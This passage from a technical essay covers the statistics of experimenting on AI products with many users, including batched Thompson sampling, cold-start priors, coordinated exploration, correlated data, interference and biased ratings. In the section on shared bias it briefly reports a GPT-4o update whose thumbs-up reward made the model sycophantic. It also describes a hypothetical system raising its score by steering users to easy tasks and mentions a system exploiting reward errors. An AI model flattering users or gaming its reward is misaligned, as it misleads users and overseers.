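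The rule also ignores how bad an option is when it isn't the best. Suppose a new way of answering medical questions has a 1 per cent chance of being slightly better than the baseline and a 99 per cent chance of being dangerous. One user in a hundred gets it at first, the same share as if the likely result were a slightly dull answer. An operator that wants to treat these cases differently has to add another limit, such as a loss budget.

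### When results arrive late

The table assumes that the algorithm learns from each user before it serves the next, but a deployed product usually learns only when it is updated. If an option has a 5 per cent chance of being best and the product serves a million users before the next update, 50,000 of them receive that option.

That is far more than the operator needs. According to the formula for rare trials, about 800 trials are enough to detect a difference of 0.05 from a baseline that is already well known. Even if the operator had to measure the baseline again on an equally large group, about 1,600 trials of the new option would be enough. If the new option is worse by 0.05, it leaves 80 fewer users satisfied over 1,600 trials and 2,500 fewer over 50,000.

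Thompson sampling assigns a percentage of users to each option, but the number of users needed to detect a difference doesn't grow with the total. If ten times as many users arrive between updates, ten times as many get the untested option, and the update comes no sooner. The operator can avoid unnecessary trials by capping the number per update.

The waste matters less over a long run. *Remote Contextual Bandits* (2022) analyses *N* copies that all act before the next update. Early on, the bound on their total regret is larger by a factor of √*N* because they all repeat the same poor policy, but this factor disappears from the bound as the run gets longer. For batches of a fixed size *B*, *Batched Stochastic Linear Bandits with 1-Bit Communication Constraints* (2026) describes an extra regret proportional to *B* that no algorithm can avoid. Such extra regret is tolerable in a product that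 chooses among the same few options for years, because it occurs only once, but it recurs in a product that keeps adding options.

Some results are late because the outcome itself takes time, such as whether a user still subscribes after three months. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) adapts Thompson sampling to learn from intermediate outcomes, which here could be whether the user came back in the first week. The better these predict the final outcome, the lower the bound on regret. If they predict nothing, the algorithm does as well as one that waits for the final results.

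When an experiment is short, a much cruder method can beat Thompson sampling. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (Che, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) simulated users from two sets of film ratings and tested several algorithms for recommending newly released films to them. The crude method shows everyone in the first batch a random film and afterwards shows each user whichever film looks best for them. With five films and 5,000 users in ten equal batches, its average regret on one dataset was 0.074, compared with 0.178 for Thompson sampling. When 35 per cent of the users arrived in the second batch, the crude method's regret was 0.057 and Thompson sampling's was 0.258.

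The crude method did badly when the first batch contained only 2 per cent of the users, and it lost to Thompson sampling in several of those tests. But a third method, which planned its exploration around the expected batch sizes, beat Thompson sampling in every test. Che and colleagues explain that Thompson sampling doesn't account for when the experiment ends, so it keeps exploring even when little time is left to use the results. The gap between these two methods narrowed in longer experiments with steady arrivals.

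### Choosing the starting share

Before the first update, an option's share of trials depends entirely on its *prior*, the distribution it starts with. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with this on the gaming platform Roblox, where an algorithm picks the thumbnail image that advertises each game. Few people who see a thumbnail go on to play, but a Beta(1, 1) prior gives a new one an expected success rate of 50 per cent. Updates come every two to eight hours, and the new thumbnail competes with that estimate until the first one.

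Their simulation shows how much this can reduce successes. Five options have success rates between 5 and 9 per cent, and a sixth, with a rate of only 1 per cent, joins halfway through. Each batch contains 10,000 users. A draw from Beta(1, 1) has a 91 per cent chance of exceeding 0.09, so the worst option should get about 9,100 users in its first batch and produce about 730 fewer successes than the best option would have. Over the whole run, there were 8,034 successes with Beta(1, 1) and 8,798 with the best version of Zhao and colleagues' method, so this batch alone would account for nearly all of the gap.

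Their method lets the operator choose the probability ε that a new option's draw beats the current best option's. The new option's prior acts like a set of imaginary trials, whose number the operator sets as a fraction *r* of the best option's real trials. The algorithm solves a quadratic equation to find the success rate in the imaginary trials that gives ε. For example, if the best option has succeeded in 900 of 10,000 trials, with *r* set to 0.01 and ε to 5 per cent, the new option starts with 100 imaginary trials and a success rate of about 5.3 per cent. It gets roughly 500 real trials in a batch of 10,000 users, and these easily outweigh the imaginary ones at the next update.

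Roblox tested the method for 20 days, assigning whole games to the different versions because all users of a game contribute to the same estimates:

| | Old system | ε = 3% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of views leading to a long enough play session | – | +0.20% | +0.19% |
| Views spent on thumbnails that did not win | 64.1% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
| New thumbnails that became the winner | not reported | 71.65% | 71.73% |

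The test doesn't isolate the effect of the prior. Whenever someone added a thumbnail, the old system threw away its data on the existing ones and reset them to Beta(1, 1). The new system kept the data, and that alone could have saved many of the wasted views.

In the last row of the table, almost three quarters of new thumbnails won, so 3 per cent was far too low an estimate of a new thumbnail's chances. Tests that gave new thumbnails 3 per cent of the traffic still found winners as often as those that gave them 10 per cent, because even 3 per cent contains enough trials on a platform this large. Roblox chose 10 per cent partly because it found winners faster and partly because game developers could hardly see a 3 per cent share on their dashboards and felt that their new images weren't getting a chance.

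### Trials that take several steps

A thumbnail is a single choice with a quick result. An assistant that repairs a program or plans a trip makes many choices in a row, and a new approach may pay off only at the end. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy (2018), in *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that copies learning such tasks together need three properties:

- *Adaptivity*: each copy uses the results of the others as they come in.
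- *Commitment*: a copy carries through a plan that takes several steps to test.
- *Diversity*: different copies test different plans.

They use two invented problems to show what happens when one of these is missing.

The *bipolar chain* is a row of 100 positions. Every copy starts in the middle and has 150 moves. One end of the row gives a reward of 100 and the other a penalty of 100, but no copy starts with information about which is which. Each move in between carries a penalty of 1. As soon as one copy reaches either end, all of them learn which end has the reward, and those heading the wrong way still have enough moves to turn round and reach it.

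In what Dimakopoulou and Van Roy call Thompson resampling, each copy draws again before every move so that it always uses the latest data. Until one of the copies reaches an end, however, each draw is equally likely to send a copy left or right, so it usually wanders around the middle until its moves run out. A random walk like this reaches an end within 150 moves about once in 10,000 attempts. If the row were twice as long and the copies had twice as many moves, it would succeed about once in 70 million. In the simulations, adding copies did not reduce this method's average regret.

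In the *parallel chains* problem, a copy picks one of ten paths, cannot switch, and gets a reward only at the end, so resampling does no harm. All the paths have the same expected reward, but some are slightly more uncertain than others. Optimistic methods such as UCB fail here because they choose the path with the highest plausible reward. Given the same data, every copy chooses the same, most uncertain path, and later copies learn nothing about the other nine. Optimism needed 100,000 copies to match the average regret that the randomised methods achieved with 100. The cautious algorithm of Wu and colleagues builds on UCB, so an operator that ran it on a million copies at once would have the same problem.

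### Seed sampling

Dimakopoulou and Van Roy solve this by giving each copy its own random number, or *seed*, which it keeps for the whole task. If an option's reward, as estimated from the shared data, has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, a copy with seed *z* acts as if the reward were μ + σ*z*.

Suppose that μ starts at 0 and σ at 10. A copy with a seed of 1 acts as if the option were worth 10, and one with a seed of −1 as if it were worth −10, so the first tries it and the second chooses another option. When results from other copies move μ to 4 and shrink σ to 1, the two values become 5 and 3, and the copies almost agree. Because each copy keeps its seed, it changes its plan only when the data change. In the bipolar chain, about half of the copies walk steadily left and half steadily right until one of them reaches an end.

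| Method | Adaptivity | Commitment | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw once, then ignore new data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Draw again at every step | Yes | No | Yes |
| Optimism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seed sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a harder test, 10,000 copies looked for the most rewarding ten-step path through a random network of 100 points. Compared with seed sampling, regret was 50 per cent higher under optimism and 191 per cent higher under Thompson resampling.

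These problems are small enough for the computer to list every state. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou, Osband and Van Roy, 2018) extended the method to neural networks. Each copy adds its own fixed noise to the shared records before training on them, so the copies learn different things from the same data. The task was to move a cart back and forth so that a pole hanging from it swung up and then balanced. A copy earned a reward only while the pole was upright and steady and the cart was near the centre.

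Copies with seeds learned this quickly, and the average reward per copy rose as the number of copies grew. For comparison, the researchers ran 100 copies of a standard learning algorithm, each of which took a random action one time in ten. None earned any reward in 3,000 actions. Swinging the pole up takes a long sequence of well-timed pushes, and isolated random pushes don't produce that sequence.

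That comparison nearly tests the claim that small variations across many copies are enough, and the result counts against it. But the copies started with no skill. A deployed assistant already does most tasks passably, so testing isolated changes to its behaviour can still show which ones help a little.

Seed sampling is also hard to use in a product whose model stays fixed between updates, because a copy can't take in other copies' results halfway through a task. *Society of Agents* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2022) studied a simpler version that suits such a product better. Each copy draws once at the start of a task and keeps that draw throughout, and the copies pool their results at the end. The paper proved the first regret bounds for Thompson sampling with many copies learning together. The bound on regret per copy falls with the square root of the number of copies, so with a million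 copies, the bound for each is a thousandth of the bound for one copy learning alone. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is as good as the bound for one copy doing all the tasks in turn and learning after each.

In the smaller version of the pole experiment, copies that drew once and ignored new data improved slowly or not at all as their number grew. This seems to conflict with the result above, but those copies had only one attempt each, so they never used what the others had found. Adapting within a task matters much less over many rounds.

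The bound of Chen and colleagues for tasks of a fixed length, though, applies only if the number of copies stays within a limit set by the size of the problem and the number of rounds. For a single choice among ten options, a million copies would need about 4,000 rounds to meet this condition, ignoring constants. *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that seed sampling also assumes every copy faces an identical environment. Users are not identical, as the section on users who differ discusses.

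### How far uncoordinated variation reaches

Suppose a better way of doing some task requires several unusual steps in a row, and that leaving any of them out gains nothing. At each step, a copy has a 1 per cent chance of making the right departure, independently of what it did before. A product with a billion interactions a day then produces the full sequence this often:

| Length of the sequence | Chance per interaction | How often it occurs |
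|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 1 in 100 million | 10 times a day |
| 5 steps | 1 in 10 billion | Every 10 days |
| 6 steps | 1 in a trillion | About every three years |

Each further step requires a hundred times as many users. One occurrence of the sequence isn't enough to show that it works, because the user might have been satisfied anyway. Even if the sequence raises the average score by an enormous 0.5, the operator needs about eight occurrences, according to the formula for rare trials. Collecting eight takes less than a day for a four-step sequence, 80 days for five steps and 22 years for six. The operator then still has to notice what those eight conversations had in common.

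Caution is much harder to make up for with more users here than it was for single actions. An operator that makes a single action ten times rarer needs ten times as many users to see it as often, but one that makes each departure in a six-step sequence ten times rarer needs a million times as many. Raising the chance of each departure from 1 to 10 per cent would produce the six-step sequence a thousand times a day, but nearly half of all six-step tasks would then contain at least one departure, up from 6 per cent.

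The calculation holds only if completing part of the sequence brings no gain. If each step helps a little on its own, the operator can find the steps one at a time, as in Box's factories.

It also depends on the steps being independent, and committing to a whole plan removes that independence. Suppose the operator lets one copy in a hundred follow a complete plan from a list of 1,000 candidates, one of which is the right sequence. That sequence then occurs 10,000 times a day, whether it has four steps or six. The gain comes from the short list, because committing to a random choice among the trillion possible six-step plans would be as hopeless as before. A language model may be able to supply such a list, since it can suggest coherent approaches, and it tends to continue with an unusual approach once it has begun one.

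The user of a committed copy faces a larger risk. Without coordination, a six-step task contains 0.06 departures on average, while a committed copy makes six with the same person, each building on the one before. If the plan is bad, it may harm the user before anyone has a result to learn from. Garcelon and colleagues' rule of evaluating a whole policy before trying it would help, but it requires data on steps that few copies have taken.

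### Choosing which answers to compare

Language models can also learn more from the same number of ratings if the operator chooses carefully what people rate. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence of this. Usually, a model writes two answers to a prompt, a person picks the better one, and a *reward model* learns to predict such choices. The researchers instead had the language model write 100 answers and used Thompson sampling to select two for comparison. They trained ten small networks whose disagreements represented uncertainty about the reward. The algorithm picked a network at random and took the answer that network scored highest, then repeated this until it had a different second answer. About 3,000 comparisons chosen this way matched the result of 30,000 ordinary ones.

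Another method in the same study chose the pair of answers whose comparison was most uncertain. It did well at first but later fell behind, possibly because it kept choosing answers that earlier results already suggested were bad.

Two years later, Asghari, Chute and colleagues made that rival method work in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026). For each prompt, a model with nine billion weights writes 16 answers, and 100 small networks predict which answer in each pair a person would prefer. The algorithm then collects feedback on the pair for which the predictions differ most. When a prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." The researchers also retrained the language model as results came in, which the 2024 study had not done. That may be why the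 method no longer fell behind, since retraining gradually removes bad answers from the 16.

This approach used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a conventional method that had used 200,000. For this kind of learning, choosing trials well can help as much as having ten times as many users. It doesn't require stranger answers, because every candidate is something the model might have written anyway, but this also means it can't find an answer that the model never writes.

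Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons. This is much less certain, because it assumes that the conventional method's curve keeps its shape up to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as they tested. Even the tenfold gain relies on frequent updates. The algorithm was updated after every 64 comparisons, or about 300 times over 20,000 comparisons. The section on live products covers how many updates a real operator can manage.

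Both studies used another AI model in place of human raters. They also judged each answer in isolation and left longer conversations to future work, so neither shows whether careful selection helps find a sequence of answers whose benefit appears only at the end.

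## Correcting the user count for shared conditions and interference

The calculations so far have counted every conversation as separate evidence, but conversations on the same day share conditions. If an outage slows the assistant on a Tuesday, ten million users may give lower scores for the same reason, and the last million scores add almost no information to the first million. Users can also affect one another's results, and all their scores can contain the same error.

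### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would teach as much as the correlated ones in hand. Suppose *n* scores each have a variance of σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *n*². There are *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², which gives

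σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

For independent scores it would be σ²/*n*, so the correlated scores are worth

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.001, 100 million observations are worth about 1,000. The first thousand are worth 500, and all the others together add only another 500. However many users there are, the total can't exceed 1/ρ.

Small variations in the conditions all users share can produce a correlation of 0.001. The correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance that comes from those conditions. In the running example the variance is 0.25, and a thousandth of that corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.016. So the correlation is 0.001 if the share of satisfied users on a given day typically differs from its long-run average by 1.6 percentage points.

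Extra days help more than extra users because each day brings new conditions. When the *n* conversations are spread over several days, with *m* on each day, the divisor becomes 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. At ρ = 0.001, ten days with ten million conversations each give about as much information as 10,000 independent observations, or 1,000 per day.

Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, points out that a dataset's effective sample size depends on the question. In one collection of documents, the same 1,000 rows counted as 217 independent rows for a cutoff at the median score and 621 for a cutoff at the 95th percentile. The difference between questions can be far larger for an assistant. Ten million conversations from one day may count as only 1,000 independent ones for predicting user satisfaction next month, but can still count as ten million for comparing two answer lengths on that day.

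### When random assignment cancels a shared shock

A *shared shock* is a condition, such as a holiday or an outage, that affects all users at the same time. Suppose an outage lowers every score by 0.1. If the operator assigned users at random to 195 or 205 words on the same day, both averages fall by 0.1 and the difference between them stays the same, so the operator doesn't need to correct for the outage.

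Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, give the textbook factor by which shared conditions inflate the variance of such a comparison:

1 + ρₛρₐ*m*

Here *m* is the number of users in each group that shares a condition, ρₛ is the correlation between their scores, and ρₐ is the correlation between their assignments. If each user is assigned independently at random, ρₐ is zero and the factor is 1. If everyone gets the same version on a given day, ρₐ is 1 and the full correction applies.

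That makes comparisons between whole days very slow. The operator might use 195 words for everyone on some days and 205 on others. The two lengths differ by 0.002 in average quality, while days vary by 0.016. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the operator needs about 980 days of each, or more than five years in all, no matter how many users it has. Comparing 300 words with 200 takes only about five days of each, because that difference is 0.03. When the operator compares whole days, it can learn faster only by testing a larger change. The same problem arises if it compares countries, or this month's model with last month's.

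### When the effect itself varies

Some conditions change the effect of the change being tested as well as the scores. Students may want longer explanations during exams than during the holidays. A randomized trial in exam week then measures the effect of explanation length that week very precisely, but the operator wants to know the effect in an ordinary week.

Abadie and colleagues show that the usual checks can easily miss the need for a correction. They simulated 100 groups of people and a treatment that raised the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowered it by 1 in the rest. In a random sample of about 100,000 people, the within-group correlations of outcomes and of assignments were both only 0.001, so the textbook factor implied practically no correction. But allowing for the groups raised the standard error from 0.004 to 0.100.

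The right figure depends on what the researcher wants to know. The smaller one is right for the average effect in those 100 groups, because the sample covers all of them. The larger one is needed when the groups are themselves a sample from many others. When the groups are days, an operator needs the larger figure, because it will apply the result to days it has not observed.

Deeb and de Chaisemartin (2019), in *Clustering and External Validity in Randomized Controlled Trials*, draw the same distinction for shocks. They reanalysed an experiment in 37 Indian villages that tried several ways of persuading farmers to buy rainfall insurance. Two of them had a statistically significant effect by the ordinary calculation, but only one did after allowing for events that affect a whole village. If the whole experiment takes place in a year without drought, however, neither this correction nor any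 other calculation on the results can show what would happen in a drought.

For the running example, let τ be the standard deviation of the slope from day to day, and *T* the number of days. The variance of the estimated slope is then

0.25/(*nz*²) + τ²/*T*

The first term is the square of the standard error calculated earlier for small changes. The second is the variance that remains after averaging *T* different daily slopes, and neither the number of users nor the size of the change affects it. Let τ be 0.02, as large as the average slope itself. If the daily slopes follow a bell curve, longer answers then do harm on about one day in six. The second term alone needs 16 days to fall to a standard error of 0.005, whatever *n* is. With changes of five words, the totals are:

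| Conversations a day | Standard error after one day | Days until it falls to 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.037 | 56 |
| 10 million | 0.020 | 16.4 |
| 1 billion | 0.020 | 16.0 |

The first hundredfold increase in users shortens the experiment by 40 days, and a second shortens it by about ten more hours. We could finish this experiment on our product in less than half a day if every day were alike.

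An operator with ten million conversations a day would also have to wait 16 days if it tried a bolder change, such as comparing answers of 100 and 300 words. Variation between days therefore slows a careful operator with enough users little more than a bold one. This supports the argument for small trials in one way, but it also means that millions of users don't teach an operator as much about the future as millions of independent observations would. Even 16 days may be too few, because consecutive days tend to resemble each other.

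True effects vary more in some fields than in others. The returns that farmers in Ghana and India get from investing at planting time, for example, depend heavily on rainfall. In *External Validity in a Stochastic World*, Rosenzweig and Udry (2019) calculated that an estimate of these returns from any single year has only a 5 per cent chance of lying within 30 percentage points of the expected return.

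Websites are presumably steadier than harvests. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes an experiment on msn.com in which the estimated effect on clicks was significant on the first day, faded over the next few and became significant again on the last. But the error ranges for most days overlapped, so noise may explain much of this pattern. The value of 0.02 for τ is therefore only an assumption, and an operator would have to measure its own τ by estimating the slope separately each day.

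### Thompson sampling when days differ

Thompson sampling changes each option's share of users over time, so even a shock that affects all options equally can produce a misleading result. Suppose two options are equally good, and both satisfy 50 per cent of users on weekdays and 60 per cent at weekends. By chance, the new option gets a tenth of the users on weekdays and nine tenths at the weekend. Over the week it satisfies 58 per cent of its users and the old one satisfies 50 per cent, only because more of the new option's users tried it at the weekend.

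Qin and Russo (2022), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, fix this with an algorithm they call deconfounded Thompson sampling. It records the context of each trial, such as the day or the user's country, and estimates how each option would perform over the normal mix of contexts. It chooses each option with the probability that it is best for that mix.

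In a simulated week with 100 users a day, where the day affected the results, ordinary Thompson sampling failed to gather the information it needed to choose well at the end of the week. The corrected version found a nearly optimal option and lost less performance along the way than dividing users equally among the options all week. But it still had to wait for the relevant days, because no algorithm can learn on a Monday how an option performs at the weekend without assuming that Monday and weekend performance are related.

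### Interference between users

*Interference* means that one user's treatment changes another user's outcome. Suppose an assistant learns to write better job applications. If half of the applicants for a job get the improved version, they get more interviews than the other half. If everyone gets it, the employer still interviews the same number of people, so the applicants as a group gain nothing. A test on half of the users would show a large benefit that disappears when everyone gets the change. Testing more people would reduce the random error in that estimate but wouldn't correct the bias.

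Interference can also hide a benefit. Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, simulated social networks whose users post more when they see their friends posting more. In such a network, a feature that encourages posting also affects the friends of the people who have it, including friends in the comparison group. The test measures little more than the feature's direct effect on each user, because the extra posts from friends reach both groups alike. It measured half the effect of a full launch in one case and a tenth in another, depending on how strongly friends influenced each other.

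On networks where people have similar numbers of friends, these fractions were the same with 10,000 users as with 100 million. Neither running the test for longer nor giving the feature to a larger share of users helped. On networks where a few people have very many friends, a larger network amplifies the effect more if each friend's influence stays the same, so the test misses more of it.

A common remedy for interference is to assign connected users in groups, so that most of a person's friends get the same version. This reduces interference but leaves fewer independent units. Wager and Xu (2020), in *Experimenting in Equilibrium*, give the example of a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries. If it randomises by country to avoid interference, its effective sample size is at most 100.

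### Wager and Xu's local experiments

Wager and Xu show that a platform can sometimes keep the precision that its full number of users would give, if it knows how users affect one another. Their main model is a market for freelance work, such as ride sharing. Each day the platform offers drivers a payment per ride, and each driver decides whether to work by comparing the expected income with what else they could do that day. When more drivers work, each gets fewer rides. Demand depends on things like the weather, which drivers can anticipate but the platform, in this model, cannot.

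Neither of the obvious experiments works well. If the platform raises pay for a few drivers, they respond more strongly than they would if everyone got the raise, because a general raise would bring out more drivers to compete for the same passengers. If it changes everyone's pay from one day to the next, the comparison includes that competition, but rain can affect profits more than the pay change does. Including more drivers in the experiment doesn't reduce that noise, so the platform would have to make large, expensive pay changes to detect their effect.

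Their alternative, *local experimentation*, works as follows each day:

1. The platform tosses a coin for each driver and offers either *p* + ζ or *p* − ζ, where *p* is the current payment and ζ is small.
2. It compares how many drivers work at each rate. This gives Δ, the response to a raise that only one driver receives.
3. It converts Δ into the response to a raise for everyone, using what it knows about how rides are shared out.
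4. It calculates how profit would change with *p*, and moves *p* in the profitable direction for the next day.

The perturbations are *symmetric*, meaning as many drivers get slightly more as get slightly less. The total number of drivers at work therefore hardly changes, so the experiment doesn't disturb the market it measures.

The conversion in the third step divides Δ by 1 + *R*. *R* is the product of two percentages: how much more likely a driver is to work after a 1 per cent raise, and how much each driver's work increases when demand per driver rises by 1 per cent. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, *R* is 0.4. A 1 per cent raise for everyone then increases the number of drivers by 0.8/1.4, or 0.57 per cent, instead of the 0.8 per cent an ordinary test would have predicted. When there are far more passengers than drivers can serve, extra demand hardly changes each driver's work, so *R* is close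 to zero and the ordinary test is nearly right.

#### How small the changes can be

Wager and Xu prove that the estimate still converges to the right answer if the perturbations shrink in proportion to *n*^(−α), where *n* is the number of drivers and α is between 0 and 0.5. The logic is the same as in the slope calculation, where the standard error is proportional to 1/(*z*√*n*), so it still falls as *n* grows if *z* shrinks more slowly than 1/√*n*.

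Wager and Xu also show that the cost per driver is at most proportional to ζ². With α = 0.25, a market with 10,000 times as many drivers can use perturbations a tenth as large. The standard error then falls to a tenth, and the bound on the cost per driver falls to a hundredth. Their claim that the platform gets its estimate "for free" in a large market is true per driver, but the bound on the total cost in this example is 100 times higher, because there are 10,000 times as many drivers.

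#### How fast it learns

Local experiments still need many days, because the weather affects every driver at once and the best payment has to suit all kinds of weather. But they need far fewer days than experiments that change everyone's pay from one day to the next. Over *T* days, the regret from local experiments grows like log *T*, provided profit has a single, clearly curved peak. Wager and Xu cite a proof by Ohad Shamir that the regret from day-to-day comparisons must grow at least like √*T*. From 100 days to 10,000, log *T* doubles, while √*T* grows tenfold.

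The difference arises because drivers on the same day face the same weather, so comparing them cancels its main effect. Wager and Xu compare this to the pairs of scores that Duchi and colleagues' guarantee relies on. They point out that a platform could get such pairs only with something like two identical cities, but that local experiments bring similar gains in a single city.

They ran 1,000 simulations of 200 days each. For the rival method, which tries random payments for a while and then settles on the best, they tested several lengths of trial period:

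| | Regret while learning | Expected regret afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Local experiments | 0.025 | 0.0045 |
| Changing everyone's pay, best result | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Local experiments, with surge pricing | 0.013 | 0.0024 |
| Changing everyone's pay, best result with surge pricing | 0.63 | 0.29 |

The regrets in this table are averages per day. The rival method's two best results in the basic market came from different trial periods, since a longer trial improves the final choice but adds more regret while it runs. Wager and Xu acknowledge that a more sophisticated rival might do somewhat better, though it would still be subject to the √*T* limit. Local experiments also benefited from simulated drivers who behaved exactly as the method assumes.

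#### What the platform has to know

The method assumes that the platform knows how much work each driver will get for any combination of supply and demand, and how its revenue depends on supply and demand. After each day, the platform must be able to see what demand was and who worked, but it doesn't need to know the weather or the drivers' preferences. The method also assumes that one day's conditions have no effect on the next.

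Wager and Xu describe a case in which this isn't enough. A health authority wants to know how many infections it would prevent by vaccinating more people. It could slightly vary each person's chance of vaccination and measure how much the vaccine protects those who get it. But vaccination also protects other people by reducing the spread of the disease, and the direct effect doesn't show how large that benefit is. Even people who don't respond to the vaccine benefit when those around them do.

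In the ride-sharing model, drivers care only about expected income, so their response to higher pay also shows how they would respond to having more passengers. A person's response to a vaccine does not show how that person would respond to living among fewer infected people, so the authority has to vary the vaccination rate between whole communities and accept the smaller sample.

*Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (Munro, Wager and Xu, 2023) extends the approach to yes-or-no treatments in markets with many goods. The platform makes small random changes to individual prices or fees to measure how supply and demand respond. It can then estimate both a treatment's direct effect and its indirect effect through prices. This again requires knowing how people affect each other, which here must be through market prices.

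An assistant's operator will often know less than that. In the job application example, the operator could work out that improving everyone's applications brings no extra interviews if it knew that employers offer a fixed number. But people also use assistants for bargaining, school essays and messages to friends, where the operator doesn't see the other people involved or know the rules by which they respond. For these uses, the operator's position is closer to the health authority's. For questions about cooking or private coding problems, interference is probably small, and the ordinary user count needs little correction.

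### A bias that every copy shares

Averaging removes errors that differ between users, but not an error that every copy makes in the same direction. Suppose the ratings have a slope of 0.02, as in the running example, but the real slope is −0.01 because longer answers look thorough and users rate them too highly. The ratings then have a bias of 0.03, and collecting more conversations only brings the estimate closer to 0.02.

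The operator then chooses 220 words, although the best length would have been 190. This lowers real quality by 0.004, although the ratings have improved. In a product with ten million daily conversations, 40,000 fewer people are well served each day.

With changes of five words, about 111,000 unbiased ratings would have a standard error of 0.03, as large as the bias. However many biased ratings are collected, their effective sample size for estimating the real slope is therefore at most about 111,000 unbiased ratings.

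A bias can also come from who leaves a rating. *Missing data as data* gives an approximate formula for the effective size of a large self-selected sample:

*f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*r*²

Here *f* is the share of the population that responds, and *r* is the correlation between responding and the answer. If half of all users are satisfied, and 1.5 per cent of the satisfied users and 0.5 per cent of the others leave a rating, then three quarters of the ratings are positive, however many there are. Since *f* is 0.01 and *r* is 0.05, all the ratings estimate overall satisfaction about as accurately as four ratings from randomly chosen users would.

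A larger survey can be less accurate than a smaller one. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of vaccination in India with official records from 2021. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, was off by 37 per cent on average, while the smaller one, with 2,700, was off by 14 per cent.

Random assignment helps here as it does with a shared shock, because a bias that is equal for two versions of the assistant largely cancels when the operator compares them. The comparison is still biased if the change being tested affects the bias, for example if longer answers look more thorough or one version makes unhappy users less likely to leave a rating.

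OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* describes a likely example. Sycophancy is the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them when the facts don't warrant it. According to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thinks user feedback probably made the problem worse, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Before the launch, tests on a small number of users suggested that people liked the new model. If people like being agreed with, testing a hundred times as many users would have given the same result with greater statistical confidence.

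Even accurate ratings can mislead when users change what they ask for. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that write emails. The better model writes such good routine emails that users start trusting it with difficult ones, where it fails more often than on routine ones. Users seldom trust the worse model with difficult emails, so most of its requests stay easy. Over two rounds, the worse model has a success rate of 86.65 per cent and the better one 81.1 per cent, although the better one does at least as well on both kinds of email. With more users, the test converges on this ranking. A system that learns from such a score could raise it by steering users towards easy tasks.

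To detect errors like these, an operator needs a different measurement, such as running both models on the same set of requests or having experts judge the answers. Fewer expert judgements are needed when the changes being tested are large. If expert judgements are as noisy as user ratings but free of the bias, 10,000 of them on answers of 100 and 300 words would give the real slope with a standard error of 0.005, which is enough to tell −0.01 from 0.02. No live user would have to receive any of those answers. Without such a check, a learning system can exploit errors in its reward, as Cursor's did (see the section on live products).

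## Allowing for users who differ

Suppose a new style of explanation raises the average score by 0.10 for 60 per cent of users and lowers it by 0.15 for the other 40 per cent. The gains and losses both come to 0.06 per conversation, so the average effect is zero. An operator that tests the change on everybody will conclude that it does nothing, and testing it on more users will only make the operator more confident of that. If only the users who like the new explanations got them, the average score would rise by 0.06. With ten million conversations a day, that is 600,000 more satisfied users, or 30 times the gain from the best answer length.

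The pooled scores may not show this. If the usual explanations satisfy half of each group, the new ones satisfy 60 per cent of the first group and 35 per cent of the second, which is still half of all users. To see the difference, the operator has to look separately at each *segment*, a group of users for whom the same behaviour is best. This is easy with two segments if the operator knows which users belong to each. By the formula for rare trials, about 200 trials in the first group and 90 in the second are enough. It is much harder when there are many segments and the changes are small.

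### The price of learning about each segment

If 100 million conversations come from 100,000 equally large segments, each segment has 1,000. The standard error of its slope is still 0.5/(*z*√*n*), but *n* is now 1,000:

| Change in answer length | *z* | Standard error of one segment's slope | Loss per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.01 | 1.6 | 0.000005 |
| 5 words | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.000125 |
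| 100 words | 1 | 0.016 | 0.05 |
| 316 words | 3.16 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

With one-word changes, the error is about 80 times the slope of 0.02 that the operator wants to measure. Matching the precision of the pooled experiment would take changes of 316 words, more than three times the "large change" of the running example. The baseline is 200 words, so the shorter answers would need a negative length. Even if such changes were possible, the loss of 0.5 per conversation would leave nobody satisfied.

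Estimating a slope this precisely still means losing 500 satisfied users, but the operator now incurs that loss in every segment. Across 100,000 segments, the total is 50 million. Smaller changes spread the loss over more conversations, which take longer to collect. With five-word changes, each segment needs four million conversations, and our product would take 110 years to collect enough for all the segments.

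More users shorten the time this takes only if they join existing segments. Someone who uses an assistant three times a day has about 1,000 conversations a year, whether the product has a thousand users or a billion. If every person were a separate segment, a larger product would have no more data on each person than a smaller one.

### Describing users by their features

A *contextual bandit* avoids learning about each segment separately. It is a bandit in which the learner sees a description of the user before choosing an option:

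1. The operator records some features of the user or the question, such as whether the user is a beginner or is typing on a phone.
2. For each option, the algorithm keeps an estimated weight for every feature. The option's predicted reward is the sum of the weights that apply to this user.
3. It usually picks the option with the highest prediction, and sometimes explores another.
4. It uses the resulting score to improve the weights of the option it picked.

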